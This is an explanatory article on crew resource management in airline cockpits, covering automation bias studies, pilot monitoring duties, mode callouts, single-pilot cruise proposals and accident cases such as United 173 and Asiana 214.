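# Crew resource management and cross-checking against automation bias in teams

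## Cockpit crews, automation bias and the origins of crew resource management

Crew resource management (CRM) is training and practice in using all of a crew's people, equipment and information to fly safely. Airlines began teaching it around 1980, after several accidents in which someone in the cockpit had information that would have prevented the crash but the crew did not act on it. Aviation law now requires CRM training for pilots and cabin crew (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026, *Whither CRM?*), and the health care, military and maritime sectors have also adopted it.

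Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The airline cockpit is a natural place to study it in teams, because the autopilot flies most of a typical flight and each of the two pilots should notice if it or the other pilot goes wrong.

### Two pilots and an autopilot

An airliner carries a captain, who is in command, and a first officer. On each flight, regardless of rank, one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The two usually swap roles from one flight to the next, so captains spend much of their working lives monitoring a junior colleague.

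With the autopilot on, the pilot flying still chooses the heading, altitude and speed and dials them into a panel below the windscreen. The pilot can also type a route into the flight management computer, which then steers the aircraft from one waypoint (a named position) to the next. How the autopilot uses these settings depends on its mode, the rule by which it is currently controlling the aircraft.

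In a descent from 20,000 to 10,000 feet, the pilot flying might set 10,000 in the altitude window and select an autopilot mode that holds a steady descent of 1,500 feet per minute. A second mode is armed, meaning that it will take over automatically as the aircraft approaches 10,000 feet and level it off. A third mode then holds the altitude. The autopilot therefore changes modes twice without anyone touching a control. If the levelling mode never armed, the aircraft would descend through 10,000 feet at the same 1,500 feet per minute, and the crew would not feel any difference.

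The flight mode annunciator is a strip of short text labels, normally at the top of each pilot's main display, that shows which modes are active and which are armed to follow. It shows which rule the autopilot is applying, whereas the knobs on the panel show what somebody asked for. The annunciator is small and silent, so a pilot has to choose to read it.

### Omission, commission and complacency

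*Automation*, a final report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka on work with Kathleen Mosier, divides the mistakes that automation bias produces into two kinds. One is the omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not signal it. Suppose the oil pressure in one engine falls and the alerting system gives no warning. The gauge shows the fall, but neither pilot looks at it because, in their years of flying, the alert has always come first.

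A commission error is following a wrong automated directive without checking it, or despite contrary information. For example, a crew might respond to a false fire warning by shutting down the right-hand engine, although its temperatures are normal. The definition covers both a crew that never checked the temperatures and one that checked them but trusted the warning more. A reminder to check might help in the first case but would not help in the second.

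Complacency is checking automation less than its reliability warrants. The standard example is Eastern Airlines Flight 401, which crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972. According to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), the crew became absorbed in a landing gear warning light, someone accidentally disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft began a gradual descent while nobody was actively monitoring the flight controls. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency appears in this kind of setting, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It appears in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

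One could equally call the Eastern crew's mistake an omission error, since they missed a descent that no automated cue had made them notice. The review treats automation bias and complacency as overlapping ideas that both centre on attention. The distinction is still useful because an experimenter can count omission and commission errors, whereas complacency is a judgement about a habit of checking. A single missed failure does not prove complacency. If a device fails once in a million hours, a pilot who checks it only occasionally may be checking often enough.

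### What an automated aid does to vigilance

Pilots missed things before cockpits had computers, so a missed event on an automated flight deck might be ordinary inattention. Testing whether automation causes additional misses requires presenting the same events with and without it. Skitka, Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick made that comparison with 80 undergraduates.

Each student completed eight flight-simulation trials on a desktop computer, each lasting a little over eight minutes. The screen had four quadrants. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for the aircraft, the task that needed the most constant attention. In another, the aircraft moved across a map, and the student pressed a button at each waypoint. A third showed four gauges whose needles occasionally entered a red zone, and the student pressed a different button when one did.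 The fourth was reserved for an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Only half the students had this aid.

The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on six others. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always accurate. The students therefore had no good reason to side with the aid when it disagreed with a gauge.

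| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses, of the 88 the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses over all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |

Students without an aid almost never missed any of the six critical events, while students with one missed about 40 per cent of them. Any button press counted as noticing an event, even the wrong button, so a miss means the student pressed nothing. Commission errors were even more common. Only one aided student made none, and 23 per cent followed the aid all six times it was wrong.

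The aided group still did better overall. Based on the table, it gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it did not. If every event mattered equally, the aid would be worth keeping. An airline cannot treat events as equal, because the one that the automation fails to announce may be an imminent collision with a mountain.

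The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It was right 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in the directives it gave, but they put the figure at about 81 or 82 per cent. They relied on it anyway, which is a reason to doubt that telling people the system makes mistakes will solve the problem. The aid also didn't free up their attention for other tasks. Skitka found no significant difference in tracking performance between the groups, and both rated the session equally difficult.

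The participants were students earning course credit, and the aid failed twelve times in just over an hour, far more often than any system certified for an airliner. The size of the effect should therefore not be applied to pilots. The direction of the effect is more robust, because the 2010 review found automation bias in experts too.

### United 173 and the NASA workshop

In the founding case of CRM, the fuel gauges worked, and the crew read them aloud to one another while the fuel ran out. This was a different problem from automation bias.

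On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 carrying 189 people was approaching Portland, Oregon. As the landing gear went down, the crew felt a thump, the aircraft yawed, and the lights confirming that the main gear was down did not come on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, later found that corrosion had let the right main gear fall free and damage the switch for its indicator light. Mechanical indicators on the wings showed that both main legs were down and locked. The captain still held the aircraft at 5,000 feet near the airport for about an hour while the crew went over the gear problem and the cabin staff prepared the passengers for a possible emergency landing.

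According to calculations in the NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the aircraft began holding with about 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute. At that rate, the fuel would last about sixty-one minutes. All the engines had stopped about sixty-three minutes after the hold began, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles short of the airport. Eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant died.

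Airliners of that generation had a third crew member, the flight engineer, so the captain had two colleagues to warn him. Both gave some warning. The first officer asked about the fuel several times, and when the captain spoke of another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain had confirmed at about 17:49 that only 5,000 pounds remained, and sixteen more minutes of holding would burn at least 3,000, but he still planned to land at about 18:05 with 4,000. Neither colleague told him that he would have at most 2,000 left. In the NTSB's reading, the first officer did not say directly that they had to get the aircraft on the ground until after one engine had failed.

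The investigators found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him. They said the other two crew members contributed because they either did not grasp how critical the fuel was or did not get their concern across. They also noted that apparently nobody was assigned to watch the fuel while the others dealt with the landing gear. Most of their recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration concerned fuel gauges and other cockpit equipment, but one was that airlines should train captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness.

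NASA researchers had been reaching similar conclusions from accident data, and in 1979 the agency held a workshop for the industry called Resource Management on the Flightdeck. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, trace American CRM to that meeting. The research presented there attributed the human error in most crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership, and the label "cockpit resource management" dates from it. (KLM in the Netherlands had already started human factors training in the late 1970s.)

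United launched the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. Its designers borrowed heavily from a corporate management course, and pilots attended seminars where they diagnosed their own managerial styles. Other early courses were similar, and many included exercises unrelated to flying. A popular one asked participants to rank survival supplies after getting lost on the Moon. Some pilots called the training "charm school", which was understandable, since a course could tell a first officer to be more assertive without specifying what to say, when, or about which instrument.

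### From manners to errors

Later courses dealt more directly with the crew's work. By the second half of the 1980s, "cockpit resource management" had become "crew resource management", and airlines were teaching briefings and group decision making. In the early 1990s, several airlines added modules on automation that taught pilots to verify and acknowledge changes to the flight computer's programming, and to fly manually in busy airspace rather than reprogram the computer. Helmreich and colleagues report that a significant percentage of pilots observed on ordinary flights did not follow these practices.

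Helmreich and his co-authors also worried that the purpose of CRM had been lost. When asked what CRM was, crews typically described it as training to make them work together better. Helmreich and his co-authors wanted to justify it more bluntly, on the grounds that people will always make errors and need one another to deal with them. On this view CRM offers three lines of defence, which they illustrate with a wrong waypoint in the flight management computer. A careful briefing and a check of the entry may avoid the error. A cross-check before anyone executes the entry may trap it. If the aircraft has already turned the wrong way, monitoring its position may still limit the consequences.

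Since the early 2000s most training has been called threat and error management, which covers dangers from outside the crew, such as bad weather, as well as the crew's own errors. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, stress that this was a large change of attitude. Earlier generations of pilots were expected to perform almost perfectly, so they had reason to play down their mistakes. A crew that expects errors can mention them with less embarrassment. Writers on CRM often divide this history into six generations, though Pollitt and colleagues think CRM's development was slower and more piecemeal than the numbering suggests.

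### When the first pilot and the machine agree

How much a second pilot helps depends on how often that pilot catches automation failures the first one misses. If the first pilot misses a failure with probability p, and the second misses it with probability q given that the first has, the crew misses it with probability p × q. For illustration, suppose p is about 0.41, the rate at which Skitka's aided students missed unannounced events. If the second pilot is equally fallible but independent of the first, q is also 0.41 and the crew misses about one failure in six. If the second pilot misses everything the first one misses, q is 1 and the crew misses as many failures as the first pilot would alone.

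Several factors could make q high. Both pilots hear the same alerts, so if an alert fails to sound, neither pilot is warned. Each may assume that the other has checked. Each may also take the other's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. The NTSB pointed out that a captain who takes a first officer's silence for agreement may grow more confident in a mistake. According to the 2010 review, automation bias can affect decisions in teams as well as in individuals.

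The wrong waypoint shows what would lower q. Once the pilot flying enters it, the computer draws a line to it on the map and the autopilot follows that line. A colleague who compares the aircraft's position with the map will find that they agree, because both come from the same bad entry. Comparing the entry with the printed chart or the air traffic control clearance can catch the error, because neither source depends on the entry. The colleague still has to speak up, and the pilot flying has to listen. An airline has to get the second pilot to check and speak up even on ordinary flights, when the autopilot and the other pilot are nearly always right.

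## Giving one pilot the job of monitoring

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, recommended "pilot monitoring" instead. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, quotes the agency as saying that it made more sense to name pilots for what they are doing than for what they are not. Many airlines adopted the title and rewrote their manuals to set out at least some monitoring duties.

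By then there was plenty of evidence that the job needed doing. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, cite a 1994 NTSB study of major airline accidents that investigators had blamed on crew error. Inadequate monitoring or challenging played a role in 84 per cent of them. That figure combines two failures because the accident reports lacked the detail to distinguish pilots who had missed the problem from pilots who had seen it and said nothing.

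### What the job consists of

The FAA's advisory circular AC 120-71B, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), gives the pilot monitoring the duty to call out potential deviations as well as actual ones. For example, this pilot should speak up when the aircraft is descending towards its assigned altitude with no levelling mode armed, because it is about to descend past that altitude.

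Advisory circulars do not bind airlines, which can comply with the law in other ways. But the law does require airlines to have procedures for the pilot monitoring and to train crews in the task, according to a later FAA circular, *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022).

The pilots can also swap roles during a flight. One assigns the role and the other accepts it, both aloud, and they briefly review the aircraft's state. The pilot flying should hand over this way before starting anything distracting, even when the autopilot is on. The crew of Eastern 401 became absorbed in a warning light, and such a handover might have kept one pilot's attention on the altitude.

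Assigning monitoring to one pilot could give the pilot flying an excuse to stop checking. The FAA's 2017 list of duties made the pilot flying responsible for managing the flight path and the pilot monitoring responsible for monitoring it, although the same circular elsewhere called monitoring a duty of both. The FAA rewrote the list in 2022 to make both pilots explicitly responsible for monitoring.

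The FAA also expects pilots to doubt their displays and look for other evidence that confirms or contradicts them. In given conditions, a known pitch (the angle of the nose) and engine power setting should produce roughly a certain airspeed, so a very different reading suggests an instrument fault. The FAA's 2022 circular adds "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare a computer's output with a rough estimate. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so a crew going from 35,000 feet to 5,000 would expect to start down about 90 miles out. If the flight management computer shows 50, someone has probably made a wrong entry.

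A check this rough catches only gross errors, but the pilot's estimate does not come from the suspect entry, as the line on the map does. If the numbers conflict at the gate, the crew can consult more sources. Close to the start of descent, they may have to make a simpler, more conservative choice.

### Through a flight

Suppose the first officer is flying and the captain is monitoring. During the climb, a controller clears them to a new altitude. The details differ between airlines, but one pilot sets the altitude on the autopilot panel and says it aloud, and the other confirms it on the main display. Altimeters measure height by air pressure, so as the aircraft passes a set height called the transition altitude, both pilots reset their altimeters to a standard pressure and compare the readings. With 1,000 feet left to climb, the captain says "one thousand to go". This call should come before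 the altitude alert chimes, so that the crew notices the approaching level-off without relying on the alert.

Pilots have less to do in cruise. The first officer attends to the flight path, while the captain talks to the company and monitors the systems. If a controller offers a short cut, one pilot enters the new route and waits for the other to confirm it before executing it. In the newest airliners, a central alerting system replaces most of the gauge-reading pilots used to do, but Dismukes and Berman point out that pilots must still scan its display and remember which problems it may not cover. Skitka's students missed events that the aid did not announce.

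During descent, the first officer calls for a checklist. At one airline, the captain then turns on the seat-belt sign, checks the cabin pressurisation and scans the flight instruments for failure flags before reading the checklist, which repeats the most critical items. For the landing checklist, the captain reads "landing gear", the first officer looks at the lights and answers "down, three green", and the captain checks them too.

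The approach has the most exact limits. One airline that Dismukes and Berman studied had three gates, at 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet. At the first two, a crew with the wrong speed or flap setting could correct it and continue. If the approach was still outside the limits at 500 feet, the pilot monitoring had to call "unstable" and the crew had to go around (abandon the landing and climb away).

### Why monitoring lapses

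Pilots can know all of this and still miss things. The FAA's 2017 circular lists several barriers to monitoring, starting with time pressure, which makes pilots rush and sometimes look without seeing. That may be what happened when a captain in Dismukes and Berman's study answered "on" to a checklist item about an air supply that was off.

Pilots also get very little feedback when their monitoring lapses. An aircraft flown by hand soon wanders if the pilot stops paying attention, but an aircraft on autopilot usually carries on as before when the pilot stops checking it. After a few hundred such flights, the check can start to feel unnecessary.

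Some pilots don't fully understand what the autopilot's modes do, so they can read the flight mode annunciator correctly and still not know what the aircraft will do next. Airlines may neglect monitoring when they train and assess crews. The FAA also acknowledges that people are bad at watching continuously for errors that seldom occur. Heavy workload makes them worse at it, but boredom and complacency also cause lapses in quiet periods.

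A joint working group of regulators and industry, set up in 2012, produced the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* in 2014, with 20 recommendations. According to Flight Safety Foundation writers, the group's founders were worried that too many of the remaining accidents involved poor monitoring, even though accident rates had fallen to historic lows. AIN's *FSF Releases Flight Path Monitoring Guide* (2014) lists time pressure, the lack of feedback and the design of flight deck systems among the barriers the group identified.

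Procedures sometimes cause lapses in monitoring, either by leaving monitoring tasks out or by requiring another task at a bad moment. The FAA gives the example of an airline that required its pilots to make a passenger announcement whenever they climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. Controllers were also likely to give the crew a new radio frequency and altitude at about that height, so while one pilot made the announcement, the other might have to hear the clearance and set it with nobody checking. The airline found the problem in a review of its procedures and dropped the announcement.

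### Planning the workload

Crews can also reschedule tasks themselves, since they can usually predict when the flight path is most likely to go wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation's guide calls these parts of a flight "areas of vulnerability". The FAA recommends training pilots to recognise them, especially when there would be little time to correct a deviation, and to arrange their work so they can pay more attention to the path. A turn or altitude change close to the ground is an obvious example.

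For example, a crew preparing for a descent with a level-off at 10,000 feet might collect the weather, load the arrival route, check it against the chart and brief the approach while still in cruise. They can call the company early or wait until the aircraft is level again. As the aircraft nears 10,000 feet, neither pilot starts a task that requires looking down for long. If a task cannot wait, the pilot monitoring does it in short steps and checks the instruments between them. After any interruption, the crew should recheck both the annunciator and the flight instruments.

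Putting off a task to monitor the other pilot goes against habit, because most people do a task when they think of it and like to finish what they start. It also requires some understanding from the other pilot. A first officer may put off loading the take-off data to watch the captain through a complicated taxi route. If the data still aren't loaded when the aircraft reaches the runway, the captain may notice the delay but not the monitoring that caused it.

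Moving work from one pilot to the other is harder to get right. The FAA wants airlines to protect the pilot flying by giving the pilot monitoring as many tasks unrelated to the flight path as possible. But monitoring takes attention too. Dismukes and Berman found a procedure that required the pilot monitoring to make every entry in the flight management computer, which overloaded that pilot during descent and approach. If an airline simply gives all the spare work to the pilot monitoring, the pilot flying will be well protected but little monitoring will get done.

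### Sixty flights from the jump seat

To study how crews monitor, Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat, with the crews' consent. He recorded every deviation from written procedures that he could see, however minor, and whether anyone corrected it. He counted 899 deviations, about 15 per flight, of which 391 concerned monitoring. Crews or others, such as air traffic controllers, caught 22 of those 391.

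| Deviation | Number | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: late or missing callout | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Monitoring: missing verification | 113 | 1 | 1% |
| Monitoring: inattention to aircraft state or position | 67 | 9 | 13% |
| Checklist use | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Primary procedures, such as navigation and aircraft control | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| All deviations | 899 | 161 | 18% |

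Dismukes and Berman estimate that fifteen deviations per flight amount to well under one per cent of the opportunities to deviate. They examined the outcomes on 31 of the flights and found that 89 per cent of deviations had no visible consequence. About 9 per cent put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or an incorrect system setting.

Nearly two-thirds of the late or missing callouts were "one thousand to go" calls, which pilots either left out or made only after the altitude alert had chimed. Although the autopilot levelled off correctly, Dismukes and Berman counted a call that followed the chime as a deviation because it no longer warned the crew independently of the aircraft's systems. Years of harmless omissions can lead to an omission error, because a pilot who waits for the chime will probably miss the level-off if the chime fails.

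Other lapses left a smaller safety margin. Eleven approaches were unstable at some point, and in eight of them the crew continued to land even though the aircraft was still unstable at the final gate. All eight became stable before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed long.

The other pilot caught 63 per cent of the deviations that somebody corrected, or about one in nine of all deviations. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether the other pilot had missed a deviation or had seen it and let it pass, and many deviations were hardly worth mentioning, so the figure does not mean that the other pilot missed all the rest.

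The same uncertainty affects their comparison of ranks. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9 per cent of first officers' deviations, while first officers caught 12.1 per cent of captains' deviations. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations, or noticed as many but mentioned fewer. An airline would need to know which, because better scanning would not help a first officer who is reluctant to speak.

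The observations had other limits. Berman worked alone, so nobody could compare his counts with a second observer's. He judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and he usually could not tell a slip from a deliberate shortcut. Crews on their first day together made more deviations per flight than other crews (18.6 against 13.9), but other differences between those flights could have contributed. Successful monitoring is also hard to see, since a pilot who glances at a gauge and finds it normal gives an observer almost nothing to record. Dismukes and Berman describe their psychological explanations for each type of lapse as "somewhat speculative".

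### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot should fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, which regulators call extended minimum-crew operations. This would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long-haul routes, and there is also a serious safety case for it. Cruise is usually quiet and the autopilot can fly it. European rules already let one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit while the other flies. The proposal would extend the time alone to between 120 and 150 minutes, and only with the autopilot engaged, no significant failures and no foreseeable trouble with weather or airspace. If the workload grew too high, the pilot flying would wake the other.

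Manufacturers would add cockpit aids to reduce workload, support from the ground, and a system to detect whether the lone pilot had become incapacitated. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, agrees that automation has made aircraft systems more resilient and given pilots better support. Its research project examined whether a flight with one pilot on duty could be as safe as one with two.

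Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined what could happen during the single-pilot period and repeatedly found that the second pilot's cross-check was missing. For example, if the aircraft departed from its target speed, the lone pilot would have to restore it immediately. An autopilot fault might set off other alerts at the same time, making it harder to find the right procedure, and nobody else would be there to question the pilot's choice. They concluded that equal safety would require an aircraft system or a crew procedure to supply the missing check. They could not estimate how well some of the manufacturers' planned systems would support the crew because the manufacturers had not provided details.

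Some results from the project's simulator experiments were more favourable to the proposal. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire as well during a single-pilot period as at other times. But the lone pilots were bored throughout, and crews found it difficult to work as a team again after an emergency had woken the sleeping pilot. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The experiment did not detect an effect on performance, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one.

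In one simulated flight, a pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error came to light only after the resting pilot returned to the cockpit. This case shows how a mistake can persist without a cross-check, but not how often this would happen.

EASA concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. Airbus was expected to continue its own development work, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025). IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation can add protection for two pilots but cannot make up for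 the loss of one. Pilots' unions have jobs at stake, and manufacturers have aircraft to sell. EASA's finding is narrower than IFALPA's position because it leaves open whether a different cockpit could provide equal safety.

On Dismukes and Berman's 60 flights, someone caught 14 of the 18 errors that crews made on the autopilot panel, which gives some idea of what an automated monitor would have to replace. Pilots have less reason to touch that panel in cruise than in a climb or descent, which helps the manufacturers' case. But when a lone pilot does dial in the wrong altitude, a system that only checks whether the aircraft is following the panel will not detect the error. The system would have to compare the setting with the controller's clearance. Rutten and colleagues suggest that single-pilot cruise might require controllers and pilots to exchange clearances as text messages, to reduce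 misunderstandings. A computer could also use those messages as an independent check on the setting.

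## Calling out and confirming automation mode changes

The two pilots have to check each new autopilot setting against the controller's clearance by saying and confirming it aloud, until a computer can make that comparison. Many airlines ask pilots to call out and confirm autopilot mode changes in a similar way, because one pilot can easily see a change that the other misses.

### A clearance to 5,000 feet

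The FAA's *Recommendation 16-3* (2016), which ACT ARC wrote to advise the agency on mode awareness, includes a sample procedure for an Airbus descending on autopilot. Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to 5,000 feet. The recommendation lists the steps without explaining each one, but most have an obvious purpose.

| Step | Who does it | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Read the clearance back to the controller | Pilot monitoring | The crew misheard the altitude |
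| Acknowledge the clearance to the other pilot | Pilot flying | Only one pilot heard it, or they heard different numbers |
| Set 5,000 in the altitude selector | Pilot flying | None (a wrong number can enter here) |
| Point at the altitude on the main display and say "5,000" | Pilot flying | A slip in turning the knob |
| Check the setting, point at it and say "5,000" | Pilot monitoring | A slip that the pilot flying did not see |
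| Select a descent mode and check that it has engaged | Pilot flying | A wrong button, or a press that did not register |
| Check the mode on the annunciator, and the flight path | Pilot monitoring | A mode that does not suit the clearance |
| With 1,000 feet to go, call "6,000 for 5,000" and confirm | One calls, the other confirms | Inattention just before the level-off |
| As the autopilot starts to level off, call "Alt star" and confirm | One calls, the other confirms | A level-off that one pilot has not noticed or did not expect |
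| Check that the altitude-hold mode has engaged | Both, silently | A level-off that the autopilot does not complete |

The readback is the only step that compares the crew's understanding with the controller's. If the captain mishears the assigned altitude as 9,000, reads that back and the controller does not notice the error, the first officer may accept the captain's version. Both pilots will then set, point at and call out the wrong altitude without disagreeing.

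The pilot monitoring's reply is the easiest step to perform badly. The captain has just heard the first officer say "five thousand" and knows that this is the right answer, so it is easy to repeat it even if the display shows something else. Pointing helps because the captain has to find the number to point at it. The pilots point at the main display instead of the knob because the display shows what the autopilot has accepted. In *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2018), the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore advises crews to confirm every action on the autopilot panel this way.

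In the specimen, the airline treats Open Descent as the standard descent mode. In this mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. The first officer can select it without announcing it, but must announce any other descent mode. Both pilots also speak up at critical moments, such as the start of a level-off, which the Airbus annunciator shows as ALT* and crews pronounce "Alt star".

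If pilots make a callout only when a mode changes, nothing prompts them to speak when the levelling mode fails to arm, because no new label appears. The "6,000 for 5,000" call doesn't have this weakness, because the aircraft will pass through 6,000 feet whatever its modes are doing. This makes it more serious that the crews Berman watched so often omitted that call or made it after the alert.

Crews can find some of these errors earlier by reading the armed modes as well as the active one. The FAA warns that a selection may have no visible effect until an armed mode becomes active, so a mistake can appear on the annunciator for several minutes before the aircraft behaves unexpectedly.

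### Two methods airlines teach

A separate script for every manoeuvre would be hard to remember, so some airlines teach a general method, such as "Verbalize, Verify, Monitor" (VVM) or "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene" (CAMI). In CAAS's sample policy, the pilot flying uses CAMI and both pilots use VVM.

When a controller offers a short cut, a first officer using CAMI confirms the new route with the other pilot and activates it. The first officer then watches the annunciator and the aircraft's track to see that the autopilot is following the route, and intervenes if it isn't. Under VVM, the first officer says what the change is, both pilots verify it, and both keep watching.

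With CAMI, the colleague has the advantage of checking the change before it takes effect. But the autopilot also changes modes by itself, and a pilot cannot confirm those changes in advance. VVM suits these changes better because whichever pilot sees the new label can say it and start the check.

For failed checks, which VVM doesn't cover, the Singapore policy has a rule to "fly the airplane". A pilot who is unsure what the autopilot is doing should switch to a simpler mode or turn the automation off, then work out what went wrong once the aircraft is back on its path. CAAS says general methods like these are easy to train and help crews, but offers no measurements to support this.

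An airline also has to decide who speaks first. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000), in a briefing note on standard calls, says a call should answer "What do I want to fly now?", which favours having the pilot who makes the selection speak first. If the first officer announces an intention to descend at a fixed rate, the captain can check whether the mode label that appears matches it. A captain who only hears the label read out cannot tell whether the first officer meant to select that mode.

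A pilot who calls out a mode change first gives the other pilot the expected answer, which makes it easier to confirm without looking. An airline could instead have the pilot monitoring read the annunciator first and the pilot flying say whether the mode is the one they wanted. The pilot monitoring would then have to look, but might not announce an automatic change while on the radio. ACT ARC does not prescribe an order and leaves each airline to define the roles.

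The Flight Safety Foundation considers the reply as important as the call, whatever the order. If one pilot omits a call, the other should suggest it. Silence can also mean that a system has failed or that the other pilot is incapacitated.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777, the pilot monitoring was his instructor, and a third pilot was watching from behind them.

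The autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain the selected speed, is central to the NTSB's account of the accident. The aircraft was too high on a visual approach, and the pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster. This mode directs the aircraft towards the altitude set on the panel, which was 3,000 feet. The aircraft was already below that, so the autopilot began to climb.

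The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it no longer controls airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

At 500 feet above the airport the speed was correct, but it was falling quickly and the engines were still at idle. The approach did not meet the airline's limits, so the crew should have gone around. At about 200 feet they realized they were low and slow, but they did not begin the go-around until they were below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

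The NTSB listed the crew's nonstandard communication about the autopilot and autothrottle among the contributing factors. It also found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the two systems worked together to control speed, partly because the systems were complex and the training and documentation were inadequate.

A call of "HOLD" might have made one of the three look at the airspeed. But a pilot who believed the autothrottle would still protect the speed could have read the label aloud and carried on. Each pilot's main display also gave a simpler warning by showing the speed falling. Ordinary monitoring of the airspeed might therefore have prevented the accident, as might better mode callouts.

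### Where pilots look

Eye-tracking experiments suggest that pilots often miss mode changes. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reviewed twenty studies of where pilots look, five of which collected data on how they monitor automation.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) had twelve professional pilots fly from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays. The twelve flights produced 418 mode changes, 247 caused by the pilots and 171 by the automation. The pilots looked at the flight mode annunciator within ten seconds of 47 per cent of the changes and between ten and twenty seconds after another 13 per cent. They never visually checked the remaining 40 per cent.

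Some of those missed looks may have been harmless, because a pilot who presses a button to descend and then sees the aircraft descending has some evidence that the mode engaged. If this explained most of the misses, we would expect pilots to look more often at changes they hadn't caused, but there was no significant difference in the experiment.

The pilot flying checked 56 per cent of the changes and the monitoring pilot checked 65 per cent. Those figures average about 60 per cent, so the 40 per cent that went unchecked seems to be the average miss rate for individual pilots, and the share that both pilots missed must have been lower. That share would be about 15 per cent (0.44 × 0.35) if their misses were independent, and 35 per cent if the pilot flying missed every change that the monitoring pilot missed.

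*Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that two pilots miss mode changes independently. With the autopilot on, both pilots paid less attention to the primary flight instruments and more to the navigation display. The pilot flying's time on the navigation display rose from 18 to 52.5 seconds, and the monitoring pilot's from 36.4 to 50.5. Jarvis calls this "parallel monitoring" and suggests that it may explain some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring. The figures show both pilots neglecting the same instruments at the same time, but they concern the displays as a whole, so they don't show how often both pilots miss the same mode change.

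How often pilots look at the annunciator seems to depend heavily on the task. In a NASA simulator study that Sarter describes, ten airline crews flew approaches that included bad weather, equipment failures and unexpected clearances. The pilot monitoring looked at the annunciator every 4.1 seconds on average, and the pilot flying every 9.5 seconds. In other simulator studies, pilots spent under 5 per cent of their time looking at it. Crews may check their modes more when they expect trouble, which would be sensible but would help little with a surprise on a quiet flight.

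### Looking without noticing

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tested whether pilots who look at an incorrect mode display recognise that it is wrong. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour simulator flight. Once during the climb and twice during the descent, the experimenters made the annunciator show a mode that would not normally appear at that stage, without changing the aircraft's behaviour.

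On each of the three occasions, between ten and twelve pilots looked at the wrong label. One pilot noticed the error on one occasion, and nobody noticed it on the other two, which is one detection in at least thirty cases where a pilot looked at the label. Glances at the annunciator averaged 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

The test was hard partly because the aircraft was flying normally, so its speed, altitude and heading gave the pilots no reason to be suspicious. A member of the research team also replaced the second pilot, so the experiment could not show whether an ordinary colleague would have caught the error. But a real mode error can look just like this at first. In the same scenario, a change of cruise altitude put the autopilot into a mode in which it would not start the descent by itself. A pilot watching only the altitude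 and speed would have seen nothing wrong until the planned descent point.

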